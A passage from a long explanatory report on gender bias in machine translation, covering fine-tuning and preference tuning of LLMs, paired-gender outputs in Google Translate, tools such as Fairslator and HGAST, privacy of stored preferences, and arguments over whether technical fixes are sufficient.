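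Even the 11.1 points may be slightly too high, because the check removed only exact English matches. "Physician" could stay in the training set if "doctor" was in the test, although both can become "Ärztin" in German. Still, learning vocabulary is a real improvement, because a system that has rarely seen the feminine word for a job needs to learn it. A team can put every job title it cares about on the list.

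WinoMT also can't detect one way this training might backfire. Each training sentence has one person and one pronoun, so a system could learn to apply the pronoun's gender to everyone in a sentence. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", it would translate the chief as a woman too. WinoMT checks only the housekeeper's gender, so it would count the translation as correct.

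In 2020, Costa-jussà and Adrià de Jorge used a gender-balanced set of real sentences from Wikipedia instead of templates. General translation quality didn't suffer, but overall gender accuracy improved only a little, and the gains were much larger for people in stereotypical jobs. A set with equal numbers of men and women can still have the women in the usual roles. Templates avoid this by putting a man and a woman in every job.

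Saunders and Byrne say they left neutral forms and sentences of unknown gender out of the fine-tuning set. For "The doctor had been busy", they expected a masculine translation by convention, and their training was not meant to change that. A team could add a third version of each sentence with a neutral German form, as a follow-up study did in 2020, but someone has to choose the form first.

### Instruction tuning of LLMs

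A team can fine-tune an LLM on instructions paired with good responses, such as a request to translate a sentence followed by its translation. The best recent results on gender cues come from tuning of this kind that wasn't aimed at gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* compares Gemma 2, a general model from Google, with two translation models that other developers built on it. The table gives the ranges across Italian, Spanish, French and German.

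| Model | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Prior Bias (masculine share with "they") |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 10–24% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43–72% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus | 64–87% | 89–93% |

TowerPlus did best in Spanish, where it got 87.0% of the pairs right, compared with 20.4% for Gemma 2. Its correct pairs were divided fairly evenly between jobs people associate with women and jobs they associate with men. But GemmaX2's tuning made the model less masculine when there was no cue, while TowerPlus's made it more masculine, so a team that wants both improvements can't count on one bringing the other.

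To find the part of the network responsible, the researchers also ranked its attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, by how much weight each gave to the pronoun while the model was writing the job title. Switching off up to 20 of the highest-ranked heads disrupted feminine translations far more than masculine ones. Manna and colleagues had earlier found only a correlation between attention and feminine forms, so this is firmer evidence that a model produces feminine forms by overriding a masculine default. The result also suggests that these heads could be a target for future debiasing, though the researchers used it only to explain the models.

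These are fairly small models, with nine billion parameters. Larger ones still make the same kind of error, at least occasionally. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as "la governante" even though the text referred to the housekeeper as "he".

Further tuning can also weaken abilities a model already has. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. Translation quality improved slightly, but the model's average score on general tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge fell by 11 points. It also became worse at following instructions about a translation's formality and the gender of the people in it. For the gender test, they told the model to use the opposite gender from the source, so that it couldn't succeed by translating as it usually does.

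EWC prevented most of the general loss but did almost nothing for gender control. It protects only the abilities that appear in the data used to calculate *F*, which here was a general collection of instructions. Only mixing examples of gender-controlled translation into the training data worked, and the benefit didn't extend to requests with a different wording. A company that adapts an LLM to its own texts should therefore retest gender control afterwards, using the prompts its users will write.

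### Preference tuning

Preference tuning shows a model two responses to the same request and trains it to favour one of them. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

*x* is the request, *y*₊ is the preferred response and *y*₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a response, and π₀ is that probability before tuning. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its original behaviour. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to their probabilities before tuning.

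*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning. This is easier than translation because the biased original gives the model a clear example of what to avoid. For translation, *ConGA* suggests building the preference pairs from translations that linguists have labelled for gender. The preferred translation is obvious when the source contains "she", but when the gender is ambiguous, whoever chooses between the two versions sets the standard for the system.

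If the team prefers each gender in half of the ambiguous pairs, a search for the most likely output would still keep picking the same form, even if the model gave each form a probability of almost exactly 50%. Preferring neutral wording would avoid this, if the team can find wording that readers accept.

Using an automatic quality score to choose the preferred translations would be cheaper but riskier, because the model would learn the score's bias toward masculine forms. One step in *FairQE* is to make a second version of a translation that differs only in its gendered words. A team could use the same step to check its scores for this bias before training on them.

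### Natural text, other languages and non-binary forms

Tuning LLMs helps most on WinoMT's template sentences, where a pronoun reveals the gender. In the TED talks annotated for ConGA, the older TowerInstruct mostly erred by adding masculine forms where the English gave no gender. If newer models behave similarly, better use of pronouns will fix a rarer error but not this one. TowerPlus may have the same problem because it defaults strongly to the masculine, but nobody has tested it on those sentences.

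The same limit applies to source languages without gendered pronouns, such as Finnish and Basque. For these languages, the default matters, and it was masculine in every system that Murillo and colleagues tested. The research also covers few languages. English–German appears in 58 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, and most language pairs outside the 25 most popular appear in only one or two.

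Non-binary and inclusive forms have improved least. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four LLMs on translating English into French, using masculine, feminine and inclusive reference translations. All four scored best on the masculine sentences and worst on the inclusive ones, by both BLEU and COMET. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since French has several inclusive spellings and BLEU counts only the one in the reference as a match.

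Training directly on inclusive text helps to some extent. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B on translations between English and gender-inclusive Polish. A small amount of tuning improved translation into English, where most of the gender marking disappears. Translation into inclusive Polish was harder, and the paper concluded that its 2,488 human-written examples, all from European legal acts, were too few and too alike for high-quality results. Saunders and Byrne had needed only 388 sentences, but their system had already learned the feminine forms it was supposed to use. A model trained on little inclusive Polish still has to learn the forms, and it needs examples from enough kinds of text to use them outside legal acts.

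## Offering several translations or asking the user

Vanmassenhove points out that even a system trained on balanced data gives only one translation where several are correct. Developers can instead leave the model as it is and show two versions, add a button that switches the gender, or ask the user which gender to use.

### Paired results in Google Translate

Until late 2018, Google Translate gave one translation per query, even when a masculine and a feminine form were equally correct. On 6 December 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that the website would show both forms for some gender-neutral words. The Turkish "o bir doktor" now produced "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Google left non-binary gender for later. At first, the feature covered only single words from English into four languages and whole sentences from Turkish into English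 (Johnson, 2018, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*).

In this first design, a classifier decided whether the query was gender-neutral, the translation system produced a masculine and a feminine version, and a final check decided whether they were good enough to show. Johnson (2020) explained in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that this worked poorly as Google added languages. The system generated the two versions independently, so they often differed in more than gender, and users got no pair for up to 40% of eligible queries. Each source language also needed its own classifier, which took a lot of data to train.

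The 2020 design starts from the finished translation. If a neutral phrase has become gendered, a second model, called a rewriter, produces the version in the other gender. The system then checks that the two versions differ only in gender. To train the rewriter, Google swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. Because "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car", a language model picked the more plausible candidate. Google reported that the rewriter produces the requested gender 99% of the time. It used the new method for Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and extended the older one to sentences translated from English into Spanish.

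Google measured the benefit as "bias reduction", the relative fall in how often the system picks a gender that the source doesn't specify. For Turkish, the old method achieved a 60% reduction and the new one 95%. If the original system had picked a gender in 90 of every 100 ambiguous queries, the old method would have left 36 such cases and the new one four or five. The reduction was at least 90% for the other three languages.

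Those figures seem hard to reconcile with the Finnish example of the doctor and the nurse, for which Google Translate still gave only one version in February 2025. The most likely explanation is that the input had two sentences and two people. According to Google's help page *Get gendered translations*, users can get feminine and masculine versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences that mention a person in fewer languages. Google also explains there that results are ordered alphabetically by label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine".

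### What other products offer

In a later version of its help page, Google still tells users that some options don't work with paired results. For example, users can't suggest a correction to a pair or save only one of its two versions.

*The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, June 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple as vendors that have added features for rewriting translations into different genders and forms of address. But its references for DeepL and Amazon are to formality settings, which control choices such as "du" or "Sie" for "you" in German, so the list doesn't show that all five offer a choice of gender. Savoldi and colleagues report gender alternatives in both DeepL and Google Translate, but only for simple sentences and only in masculine and feminine forms. Their 2025 review found that, with rare exceptions, the major online NMT services couldn't produce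 gender-inclusive translations.

### Rewriters and prompts

Academic researchers have built rewriters too, including ones for Arabic and Greek. Ten of the 133 papers in the 2025 review propose one. Because a rewriter needs only the finished translation, a buyer can add it to a system whose model and training data are secret.

Some rewriters produce gender-neutral wording. In English, this mostly means changing pronouns and verbs, so "she says she is late" becomes "they say they are late". Italian is harder because neutral wording often requires a different noun, such as "il corpo docente" (the teaching staff) instead of "i professori" (the professors). Google's check that two versions differ only in gender would be much harder to apply here, since "teaching staff" also changes the meaning slightly.

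With an LLM, the user can specify a gender or ask for neutral wording in the prompt. In 2019, Amit Moryossef and colleagues tried something similar with NMT by putting phrases such as "She told him:" before a sentence so that the system would pick up the genders of the speaker and the listener. Their method covers only those two roles, whereas an LLM prompt can describe anyone in the text.

*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) tested prompts for neutral Italian on 750 English sentences, each with at least one expression that would normally be gendered in Italian. Savoldi and colleagues describe the results of this and a related study as promising when the prompt includes brief instructions and a few examples, although results vary widely between LLMs. The compilers of the sentences made sure that a neutral translation was feasible for every ambiguous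 person, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary text.

Asking for every version at once worked badly with early models. Vanmassenhove had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, translate 50 English sentences into Italian. When the prompt simply asked for a translation, two of the translations contained gender errors, and 43 others lacked at least one valid alternative. When it asked for all gender alternatives, 16 translations were fully correct, but half still lacked at least one valid alternative and 17 had errors. Every missing alternative was feminine. The model also changed the people mentioned in a sentence about "my mother", offering further versions about a father, a brother and a sister.

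GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these counts are weak evidence about current models. The Chinese test from early 2026 suggests that stating gender clearly now usually works for one person. Vanmassenhove's other concern is less dated. Users often don't know that the target language marks gender differently from their own, so they have no reason to ask.

### How fast the versions multiply

If a text has *n* people of unknown gender and the target language has *k* forms for each, there are *k*ⁿ possible translations. With masculine and feminine forms, three people give 2³ = 8 translations. Adding a neutral form raises that to 3³ = 27.

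| People of unknown gender | Versions with two forms | Versions with three forms | Questions, one per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 10 |

How often this matters depends on the text. For *gENder-IT*, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021) had linguists tag the people in 695 English sentences from TED talks as female, male or ambiguous. Of the 950 tags, 622 were ambiguous, but only 157 sentences needed more than one Italian translation (the paper also gives this figure as 114). Italian usually drops the subject pronoun, so "Why did I send her home?" has the same translation whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The *n* in the formula therefore counts only the people whose gender the translation has to show.

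Only 23 sentences needed more than two versions. One of them describes a search for the world's best protein folder, who turned out not to be a professor at MIT or a student at Caltech. It has eight Italian versions because it leaves three people's genders open. Savoldi and colleagues cite the study as showing that realistic sentences can have over 10 alternatives. Vanmassenhove and Monti don't give that number, but their tags distinguish up to six people of unknown gender in a sentence, and four such people would produce 16 versions if Italian marked the gender of each.

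A pair of translations would therefore be enough for most of these sentences individually, but not for a document, where the same people recur across sentences and their gendered forms have to stay consistent. A page about five colleagues has 32 possible versions, even if no sentence mentions more than one of them.

The number also depends on what counts as evidence of gender. Vanmassenhove and Monti did not count first names, because naming customs vary and a name may not match a person's pronouns. They tagged Vera in "Vera was dead" as ambiguous, and made an exception only for public figures whose pronouns they could look up. A product that followed this rule would misgender fewer people whose names don't match their pronouns, but it would also interrupt users to ask about names like Vera.

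### Fairslator: one question per person

A user who can't choose among 1,024 versions may still be willing to answer ten questions (see the last column of the table). Fairslator, a web tool that Michal Měchura started as a personal project in 2022, works this way. It takes a source text and a translation from any MT system, looks for ambiguities, asks the user about them and rewrites the translation to fit the answers. It covers English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and handles forms of address as well as gender.

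The University of Vienna now backs a rebuilt version. Měchura describes three steps. In an invented example, an MT system has translated "The doctor called my teacher" into German as "Der Arzt rief meinen Lehrer an", which makes both people men.

1. **Preparation.** The software analyses the grammar of both sentences, works out which words refer to the same person, and matches "doctor" to "der Arzt" and "my teacher" to "meinen Lehrer".
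2. **Detection.** It compares the sentence pair with a catalogue of patterns that are typical of biased translations, such as an English noun without gender matched to a masculine German one. For each match it prepares a question in plain English and the possible rewrites.
3. **Rewriting.** If the user answers that both people are women, the translation becomes "Die Ärztin rief meine Lehrerin an". The article and the possessive have to change along with the nouns.

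The user never needs to see the German grammar. But the tool can ask only about patterns in its catalogue, and someone has to write those patterns for each language pair. It can also make a mistake in the first step. In "The doctor called my teacher before she left", "she" could refer to either person. If the software links it to the doctor, it may skip a question it should have asked.

In June 2026 all this was still a plan. Měchura called the existing tool a proof of concept built on unsuitable technology, and intended to rewrite it from scratch as open-source software that others could add languages to. The new version would be able to pass some tasks to an LLM.

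It is also meant for professional translators, who would accept or reject a prepared rewrite with one click. This could save some of the extra time that feminine versions took in the post-editing experiment. Repeating that experiment with the rewrites on screen would show how much time they save.

### HGAST: inferring gender from the voice

Another design guesses the speaker's gender instead of asking. In September 2026, researchers led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore presented HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation). It corrects translations of spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, where verbs can show the speaker's gender. For "I went", a man says "gaya" in Hindi and a woman says "gayi". Most MT models use the masculine for the speaker by default, according to *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation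 systems* (2025), so a woman's speech may be translated with masculine verbs.

Like Fairslator, HGAST works on the output of an existing system and requires no retraining. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice, finds the verb form in the sentence that should match, makes verified word substitutions with a controlled language model, and checks that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for women speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi.

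That is a large benefit for women, who get the right verbs without doing anything. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men use a system that always chooses the masculine and so misgenders all the women. If a voice detector is right for 98% of each group and the corrections are perfect, the number of people misgendered falls from 1,000 to 40.

However, those 40 people are not a random sample, because a detector that relies on features such as pitch will tend to fail for the same people every time, including some women with low voices, some men with high voices and some transgender people. If the detector classes a transgender man's voice as female, the "correction" replaces the masculine default, which was right for him, with the wrong verb. A detector with two categories also cannot give a correct result for a non-binary speaker who wants neither form. An accuracy figure for women speakers does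 not show any of these errors.

Removing the gender detector wouldn't necessarily stop a system from guessing the speaker's gender. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues explain in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* that ordinary speech translation models either default to the masculine or rely on "possibly-misleading vocal traits". The researchers instead control the speaker's gender in the translation directly. Conti, Fucci and colleagues write in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that researchers still don't understand well how the models make this choice. HGAST, by contrast, makes the guess in a separate step, which its developers could replace with a setting that lets speakers choose a verb form once. The other three steps could stay the same.

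For an app that someone uses every day, the setting seems clearly better, since the user only has to answer one question and it also works for people whose voices the detector misclassifies. Using the voice is easier to justify for old recordings of people who can't be reached. Even then, a name or a remark in the recording may be better evidence, and an editor should be able to overrule the software.

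### What the user has to know and reveal

Paired results, prompts and questions all rely on the user, but to different degrees. If the product detects an ambiguity, a pair of results draws the user's attention to it, which a prompt does not. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues had DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini translate "The girl met with her partner" into Italian, German and French, and all 12 translations made the partner a man. A woman who doesn't read Italian would have no way of noticing if a translation made her girlfriend a man.

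Users who don't know the target language need the options explained. "Profesor" and "profesora" mean little to them without the labels "masculine" and "feminine", and a neutral form may need a note on who uses it and how readers are likely to react. Non-binary people differ in which forms they prefer, so one neutral option won't suit everyone.

Even when a user correctly states a person's gender, a translation tool may choose the wrong form. The Italian conductor Beatrice Venezi asked the presenters of the Sanremo song festival to call her "direttore d'orchestra", the masculine title, although the feminine "direttrice" exists. Vanmassenhove and Monti mention the case because some people, including women, feel that feminine titles carry less prestige. A tool that asked only whether the conductor was a woman would have given her the title she didn't want, so it would do better to ask which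 title to use.

Asking about the form is also better for privacy, because a user can request "profesora" without making a statement about identity. Repeating the request for every text is tedious, so a service could remember it. LLM providers already use past chats to adapt their answers. Savoldi and colleagues see such personalisation as a way to respect people's different preferences, but warn that it can involve sensitive data about gender and encourage users to disclose personal information. A stored preference could reveal that someone is transgender or non-binary to an employer who shares the account, or to anyone who obtains the data. Storing the preference on the user's device and making it easy to delete would reduce the risk.

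Users often don't have the right to disclose the gender of a person in the text. Someone translating a colleague's biography may know that the colleague is non-binary but not have permission to tell a software company. Many users don't know the person's gender. Writers usually know who is in their own texts, but people also use MT to read texts by strangers, and a reader who needs a translation of a Finnish news story can't say whether "hän" refers to a man or a woman.

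In bulk translation there may be no user to ask. If a shop translates 10,000 customer reviews and each leaves the reviewer's gender unclear, answering one question per review at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours, and the shop's staff wouldn't know most of the answers. They could contact the reviewers or infer gender from account names, though using names brings back the problem with Vera. More realistically, they would give the system a standing instruction, such as to use neutral wording wherever it reads naturally, but someone would still have to decide what the system should do where neutral wording sounds unnatural.

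The university from the earlier example needs both approaches. It can store its current staff's preferred forms, with their consent, and apply them to every new translation. But it has to choose a default for its archive of old newsletters, which mention many people who left decades ago.

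## Whether technical measures can be enough

Even with a better translation system, the university would still have to decide which default to use for its old newsletters. Many researchers conclude from cases like this that better engineering is not enough. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues wrote that "engineering interventions alone are not a panacea". They called gender bias in MT a socio-technical problem, meaning that its causes, effects and standards of success are partly social and partly technical. They gave the point only two sentences, at the end of a long review of debiasing methods, so the reasoning behind it needs explaining.

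### The argument in four premises

1. When the source is ambiguous, the text does not determine the right gender.
2. A standard for these cases therefore has to come from outside the text, and people disagree about standards and change their minds.
3. Engineering can meet a standard, but it can't justify one.
4. Some harm arises from how people and institutions use translations, beyond the model.

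If these arguments are correct, technical measures alone are not enough, even if they include changes to the interface as well as to the data, model and output. The argument about standards applies only to ambiguous source texts, but the argument about use applies to any text and would hold even if the other arguments failed.

The first premise applied when Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in their test sentences. They stopped scoring the translations as right or wrong because, without a cue, "there is no notion of correctness". *ConGA* overlooks this when it takes masculine translations of ambiguous people as a sign that models make too little use of contextual cues. It calls a person ambiguous only if the English gives no cue to gender, so the models had no cue to use.

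People who want equal treatment can disagree about which wording achieves it. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024), in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, describe their mother tongue, Bengali, which has around 300 million native speakers and no gendered third-person pronouns. Some Bengali nouns, such as the word for "teacher", have a basic form traditionally used for men and a longer form for women. A growing movement uses the basic form for everyone, to avoid constantly dividing people into two genders. In German and Italian, many people with similar aims instead want a separate feminine title that makes women visible.

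The invented example of 1,000 people in the same job shows why engineering can't settle such disputes. A system needed one share of feminine translations to make the fewest errors, another to match the workforce and a third to give women and men the same chance of a correct form, so no system can meet all three standards. An engineer can build a system to meet any one of them and calculate how many women and men it will misgender, but can't calculate whether the errors affecting women or those affecting men matter more.

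The harm beyond the model partly depends on contracts. In the post-editing experiment, feminine versions took about twice as long to correct, and the payment scheme determined whether the customer or the translator bore the cost. Ghosh and Chatterjee add that people may publish wrong translations online, where developers collect them as training data for later systems. According to the 2021 survey, fluent output can also hide mistakes from readers, who may not know that a machine translated the page.

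### What a review of 133 papers can show

The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues provides the fullest evidence on how researchers have approached the problem. On 11 December 2024, they searched the titles and abstracts of the more than 100,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research. The search returned 308 papers, and they kept the 133 that were mainly about machine translation and people's gender. Two of the researchers each read half of these and discussed the borderline cases.

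| Finding | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly about gender bias | 108 of 133 | 81% |
| Of those, discussed possible harm to disadvantaged groups | 58 of 108 | 54% |
| Of those, treated bias as purely technical or linguistic | 50 of 108 | 46% |
| Treated gender as binary | 105 of 133 | 79% |
| Proposed a way to reduce bias | 51 of 133 | 38% |
| Used human evaluation | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Studied gender in combination with another social category | 5 of 133 | 4% |

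Of the 40 papers with human evaluation, 27 had people, often linguists, check a system's output. Another 12 surveyed people who might be affected, and all 12 surveys were about language that includes non-binary people. One paper involved potentially affected people in the research itself.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that there is "no simple technical solution to bias". The counts support part of this conclusion, since a decade of work, including 51 proposals, has not produced the quick fix that Schiebinger's workshop guests promised. The counts also show that researchers seldom checked their methods with the people the translations describe.

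The review's findings don't show that a technical solution is impossible. The lack of a clear winner among the 51 proposals is equally consistent with a hard engineering problem that nobody has solved yet. Treating bias as technical isn't necessarily a fault, either. A paper on why systems ignore "she" can call the result an error without a theory of society. The review doesn't separate the 50 technical or linguistic papers by whether gender is clear or ambiguous in the source text, so we can't tell from it how many left out an argument they needed.

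The choice of archive also affects the counts. Engineers publish in the ACL Anthology, while Schiebinger's column appeared in *Nature* and Ghosh and Chatterjee wrote their chapter for a book on translation and interpreting. The 46% figure therefore probably overstates how technical the whole discussion is. It may still be a fairly accurate description of the people who design the systems.

The review's main limitation is that it has no comparison group. To test whether technical work alone falls short, researchers would have to compare it with projects that also used other expertise, and there are too few of those for a comparison. The case for the four premises therefore rests more on argument than on these figures. One such argument, from the review itself, is that researchers have not agreed on what an unbiased system would be.

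### Abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains how technically sound work on fairness can go wrong. Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them. They describe five traps that people can fall into when they ignore the system around a tool. Their examples come mostly from courts and hiring, so the translation examples below are invented.

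The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A tool that scores defendants' risk may come with a guarantee of equal treatment, but judges decide who goes to jail, and they may follow the score in some cases and not in others. Similarly, a translation agency's system might misgender 10% of women and 10% of men, and so pass a test of equal accuracy. If the agency's editors catch 90% of the errors that turn men into women, because those look odd to them, but only half of the errors that turn women into men, the published texts will misgender 1% of the men and 5% of the women.

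The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a solution where the social context is different. A program that adds feminine job titles might suit a German employer, but it would work against Bengali speakers who use one form for everyone. Selbst and colleagues warn that labelling code "fair" encourages such reuse, and recommend that researchers describe the intended uses and limits of their code.

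The formalism trap is to assume that a mathematical definition can capture everything fairness means. In a dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score, the news organisation ProPublica objected that error rates differed between groups. The company behind the score replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Nobody can use mathematics to decide which definition is right. Fairness can also depend on procedure. In American law, firing someone because of her gender is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. Similarly, two Italian websites might both call a woman "direttore d'orchestra", one because she asked for the masculine title and the other by default. A test of the output alone would score them the same.

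The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a technology will change people's behaviour. Staff who notice that "the doctor" always becomes masculine in translation might start writing "the woman doctor" in English. The translations would improve, but "doctor" alone would increasingly mean a man in the English text.

People fall into the solutionism trap when they overlook the possibility that the best solution involves no technology. For a web page about five colleagues, emailing each of them to ask which title to use would be faster than any debiasing project.

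Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, so that a team starts by considering whether to build anything at all. Next it should consider:

- whether the tool will change the setting in a predictable way
- whether the tool can handle a contested idea of fairness
- whether its assumptions fit the place where people will use it
- whether the analysis includes the people involved as well as the data

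This advice is difficult to apply because it has no obvious stopping point, since every user belongs to an organisation and every organisation belongs to a society. The researchers accept that nobody can design for everything, so they propose including at least one social element, such as the agency's editors, along with the technology.

### Fixed systems and changing concepts

Katta Spiel, an assistant professor at TU Wien who studies marginalised perspectives on computing, took the criticism further in "Dynamic Concepts — Static Machines", a keynote at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* on 15 June 2026. According to the abstract, there is a "fundamental mismatch" between the rigid constraints of any machine-based approach and the changing concepts, such as gender, that govern how people deal with each other. Spiel argues that the usual remedies, including adjusted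 algorithms, more data, synthetic data and advice on editing, are all driven by the idea of a gender-inclusive utopia, and wanted the field to reconsider that goal.

Gender-neutral pronouns show that usage changes. Another keynote speaker, the linguist Sofie Decock, presented survey experiments on them in Dutch, French and Norwegian, where they are recent and only partly codified. Part of her research tracks how familiar speakers are with them and how attitudes are changing. A model trained on text from before a pronoun spread will seldom produce it without prompting.

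But the mismatch is a matter of degree, because developers can retrain a model, users of an LLM can describe a new form in the prompt, and human translators fall behind too. Decock also reported that targeted training in non-binary language significantly improved interpreters' fluency and accuracy, so they had not simply picked up the new usage from the society around them. Spiel's contrast is therefore strongest as an argument against declaring any system finished, since someone has to notice that usage has changed and decide whether to update the system.

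Spiel also objects to the goal itself, and updating would not answer that objection. When groups of speakers disagree, even a system retrained every night would have to follow one of them.

### Whether bias can be fixed at all

Some critics make a stronger claim than the four premises support. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of toolkits for AI ethics, warns that the word "toolkit" may lead people to expect a solution. Its example is the belief that AI systems can be "de-biased", "which they cannot be". It recommends reducing the systems' potential for harm instead.

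In the 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues come close to this position. They doubt that an unbiased system is attainable and suggest that asking whether bias can be fixed could be misguided. But they conclude more carefully, rejecting a "single, definitive technical fix", which leaves room for many partial fixes that developers revise over time. Selbst and colleagues state that their criticism doesn't make fair machine learning impossible.

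The strong claim is true if it means that no system can satisfy every standard at once, as the example of the 1,000 people shows. It is also true if "bias" means any consistent tendency, since always using neutral forms is a consistent tendency, but some bias is harmless by that definition. The claim is false if it means that no system can meet even one standard. A developer can require a feminine form for every "she" in a test set and count the failures, and some systems already pass demanding tests of this kind for simple cues.

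The difference matters in practice because someone who believes bias can't be fixed has little reason to prefer a system that misgenders 5% of women to one that misgenders 50%.

### Clear sources and wider context

Engineers can object that many of the worst errors are fixable. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues tested translation into German of an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting to be "un ballerino sexy" (a sexy dancer) since boyhood. The Italian is unmistakably masculine, but DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer a woman. ChatGPT and Gemini got it right. One sentence can't show that LLMs are better in general, but a larger test also found progress. Manna and colleagues found that TowerInstruct, the version of Llama 2 tuned for translation, got 37% of the "he" and "she" pairs right in Italian, compared with 13% for Llama 2.

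This objection is valid and limits the argument considerably. In the TED talks that Vanmassenhove and Monti annotated, fewer than a quarter of the sentences needed more than one Italian translation. For the rest, the dispute over standards doesn't arise, and better engineering may be enough.

Even here, a team may have to decide whether to release a system that is better for some people but worse for others, or wait for one that is better for everyone. Manna and colleagues describe TowerInstruct's gains as "a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement", because the model became much more accurate for women and somewhat less accurate for men.

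A related objection is that wider context will make ambiguity rare. An NMT model such as NLLB typically handles up to 512 tokens at once, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM from 2024, could handle up to two million. If a report calls someone "the engineer" on page 1 and "she" on page 30, only a system that processes both pages together can use the pronoun to translate "engineer".

Giving a system more context will reduce the number of ambiguous cases but can't eliminate them. A system could read all of *Rebecca* and still not learn the cook's gender, and a job advertisement describes someone the employer hasn't chosen yet. More text also gives a model more stereotypes to act on. Ghosh and Chatterjee describe tests in which GPT-3 translated Bengali sentences with neutral pronouns into English. It used "he" for doctors but switched to "she" when a sentence also mentioned cooking or cleaning the house,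 although neither is evidence of gender. GPT-3 is an old model, but any system that reads more context has to distinguish evidence of gender from stereotypes.

### Choice, product design and harm in use

If people disagree about the right form, a product could let each of them choose. This works very well for someone translating their own biography. Savoldi and colleagues cite a survey by Anne Lauscher and others in which people disagreed about how to translate English neopronouns. Individual choice would give each of them the form they prefer, so the disagreement would matter little.

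Asking users which gendered form they want works when they are translating texts about themselves. When the text is about someone else, the user may choose a form that person would reject, or an employer may require a form the user dislikes. Designers also decide which forms to offer and which one the tool uses if nobody chooses.

One could object that this is just ordinary product design. Designers choose date formats, currencies and forms of address without consulting a sociologist, and an engineer who speaks Italian may know what Italian readers expect. The objection is right that nothing in the four premises prevents an engineer from setting the standard, but the third premise concerns the kind of reason needed to set it, whatever the person's job. An engineer who chooses neutral wording because readers prefer it is relying on evidence about readers, and can be wrong about what they prefer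 even if the code is perfect.

Gender also differs from a date format because the person harmed by a bad choice is often not the customer. A company that gets dates wrong will hear from its users, but a woman whom a foreign website calls "he" may never see the page. Selbst and colleagues warn that designers can become "accidental kingmakers" by favouring the concerns of people who already have access to those designers. For low-stakes uses, such as getting the gist of a restaurant review, a sensible default and a short explanation seem enough.

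An institution can still cause harm in use even if the original translation was correct. Correct translation would prevent much of the harm in the post-editing experiment, since a system that produced the requested feminine forms would save most of the extra time. But a correct translation can become wrong when a person changes how they want others to refer to them, and a model can't correct a page that the university has already published. The person needs someone to contact and a webmaster who will make the change.

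This premise therefore still holds, but it has less evidence behind it than the others. Researchers have measured the time that editors spend on gendered forms. Wrong translations could plausibly feed back into training data, but Ghosh and Chatterjee raise this only as a possibility and present no new data. This is not enough evidence to assume that harm beyond the model is larger than the harm from plain errors.

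### Whether the conclusion is too weak

The most damaging objection may be that the conclusion is true but too obvious to be useful. Engineering alone isn't enough to make a bridge safe either, because people also have to decide how much traffic it should carry and inspect it.

The conclusion is too weak to settle how a team should divide its spending between linguists and training data, or which standard it should adopt. A team whose system still turns "she" into "he" should probably fix that error before commissioning a survey on neutral wording.

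The argument's premises are more useful than its conclusion. A team should report results for clear and ambiguous sources separately, because ambiguity limits what can be scored as correct. Standards vary, so the team should name the one it used, with a date. Engineering doesn't justify the choice of standard, so the team should also record who made it and why. Some harm appears only in use, so someone should check published translations as well as test sentences. If a supplier calls a product "unbiased", a buyer can ask which standard it meets and on what kind of text.

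### Official guidance that engineers could not follow

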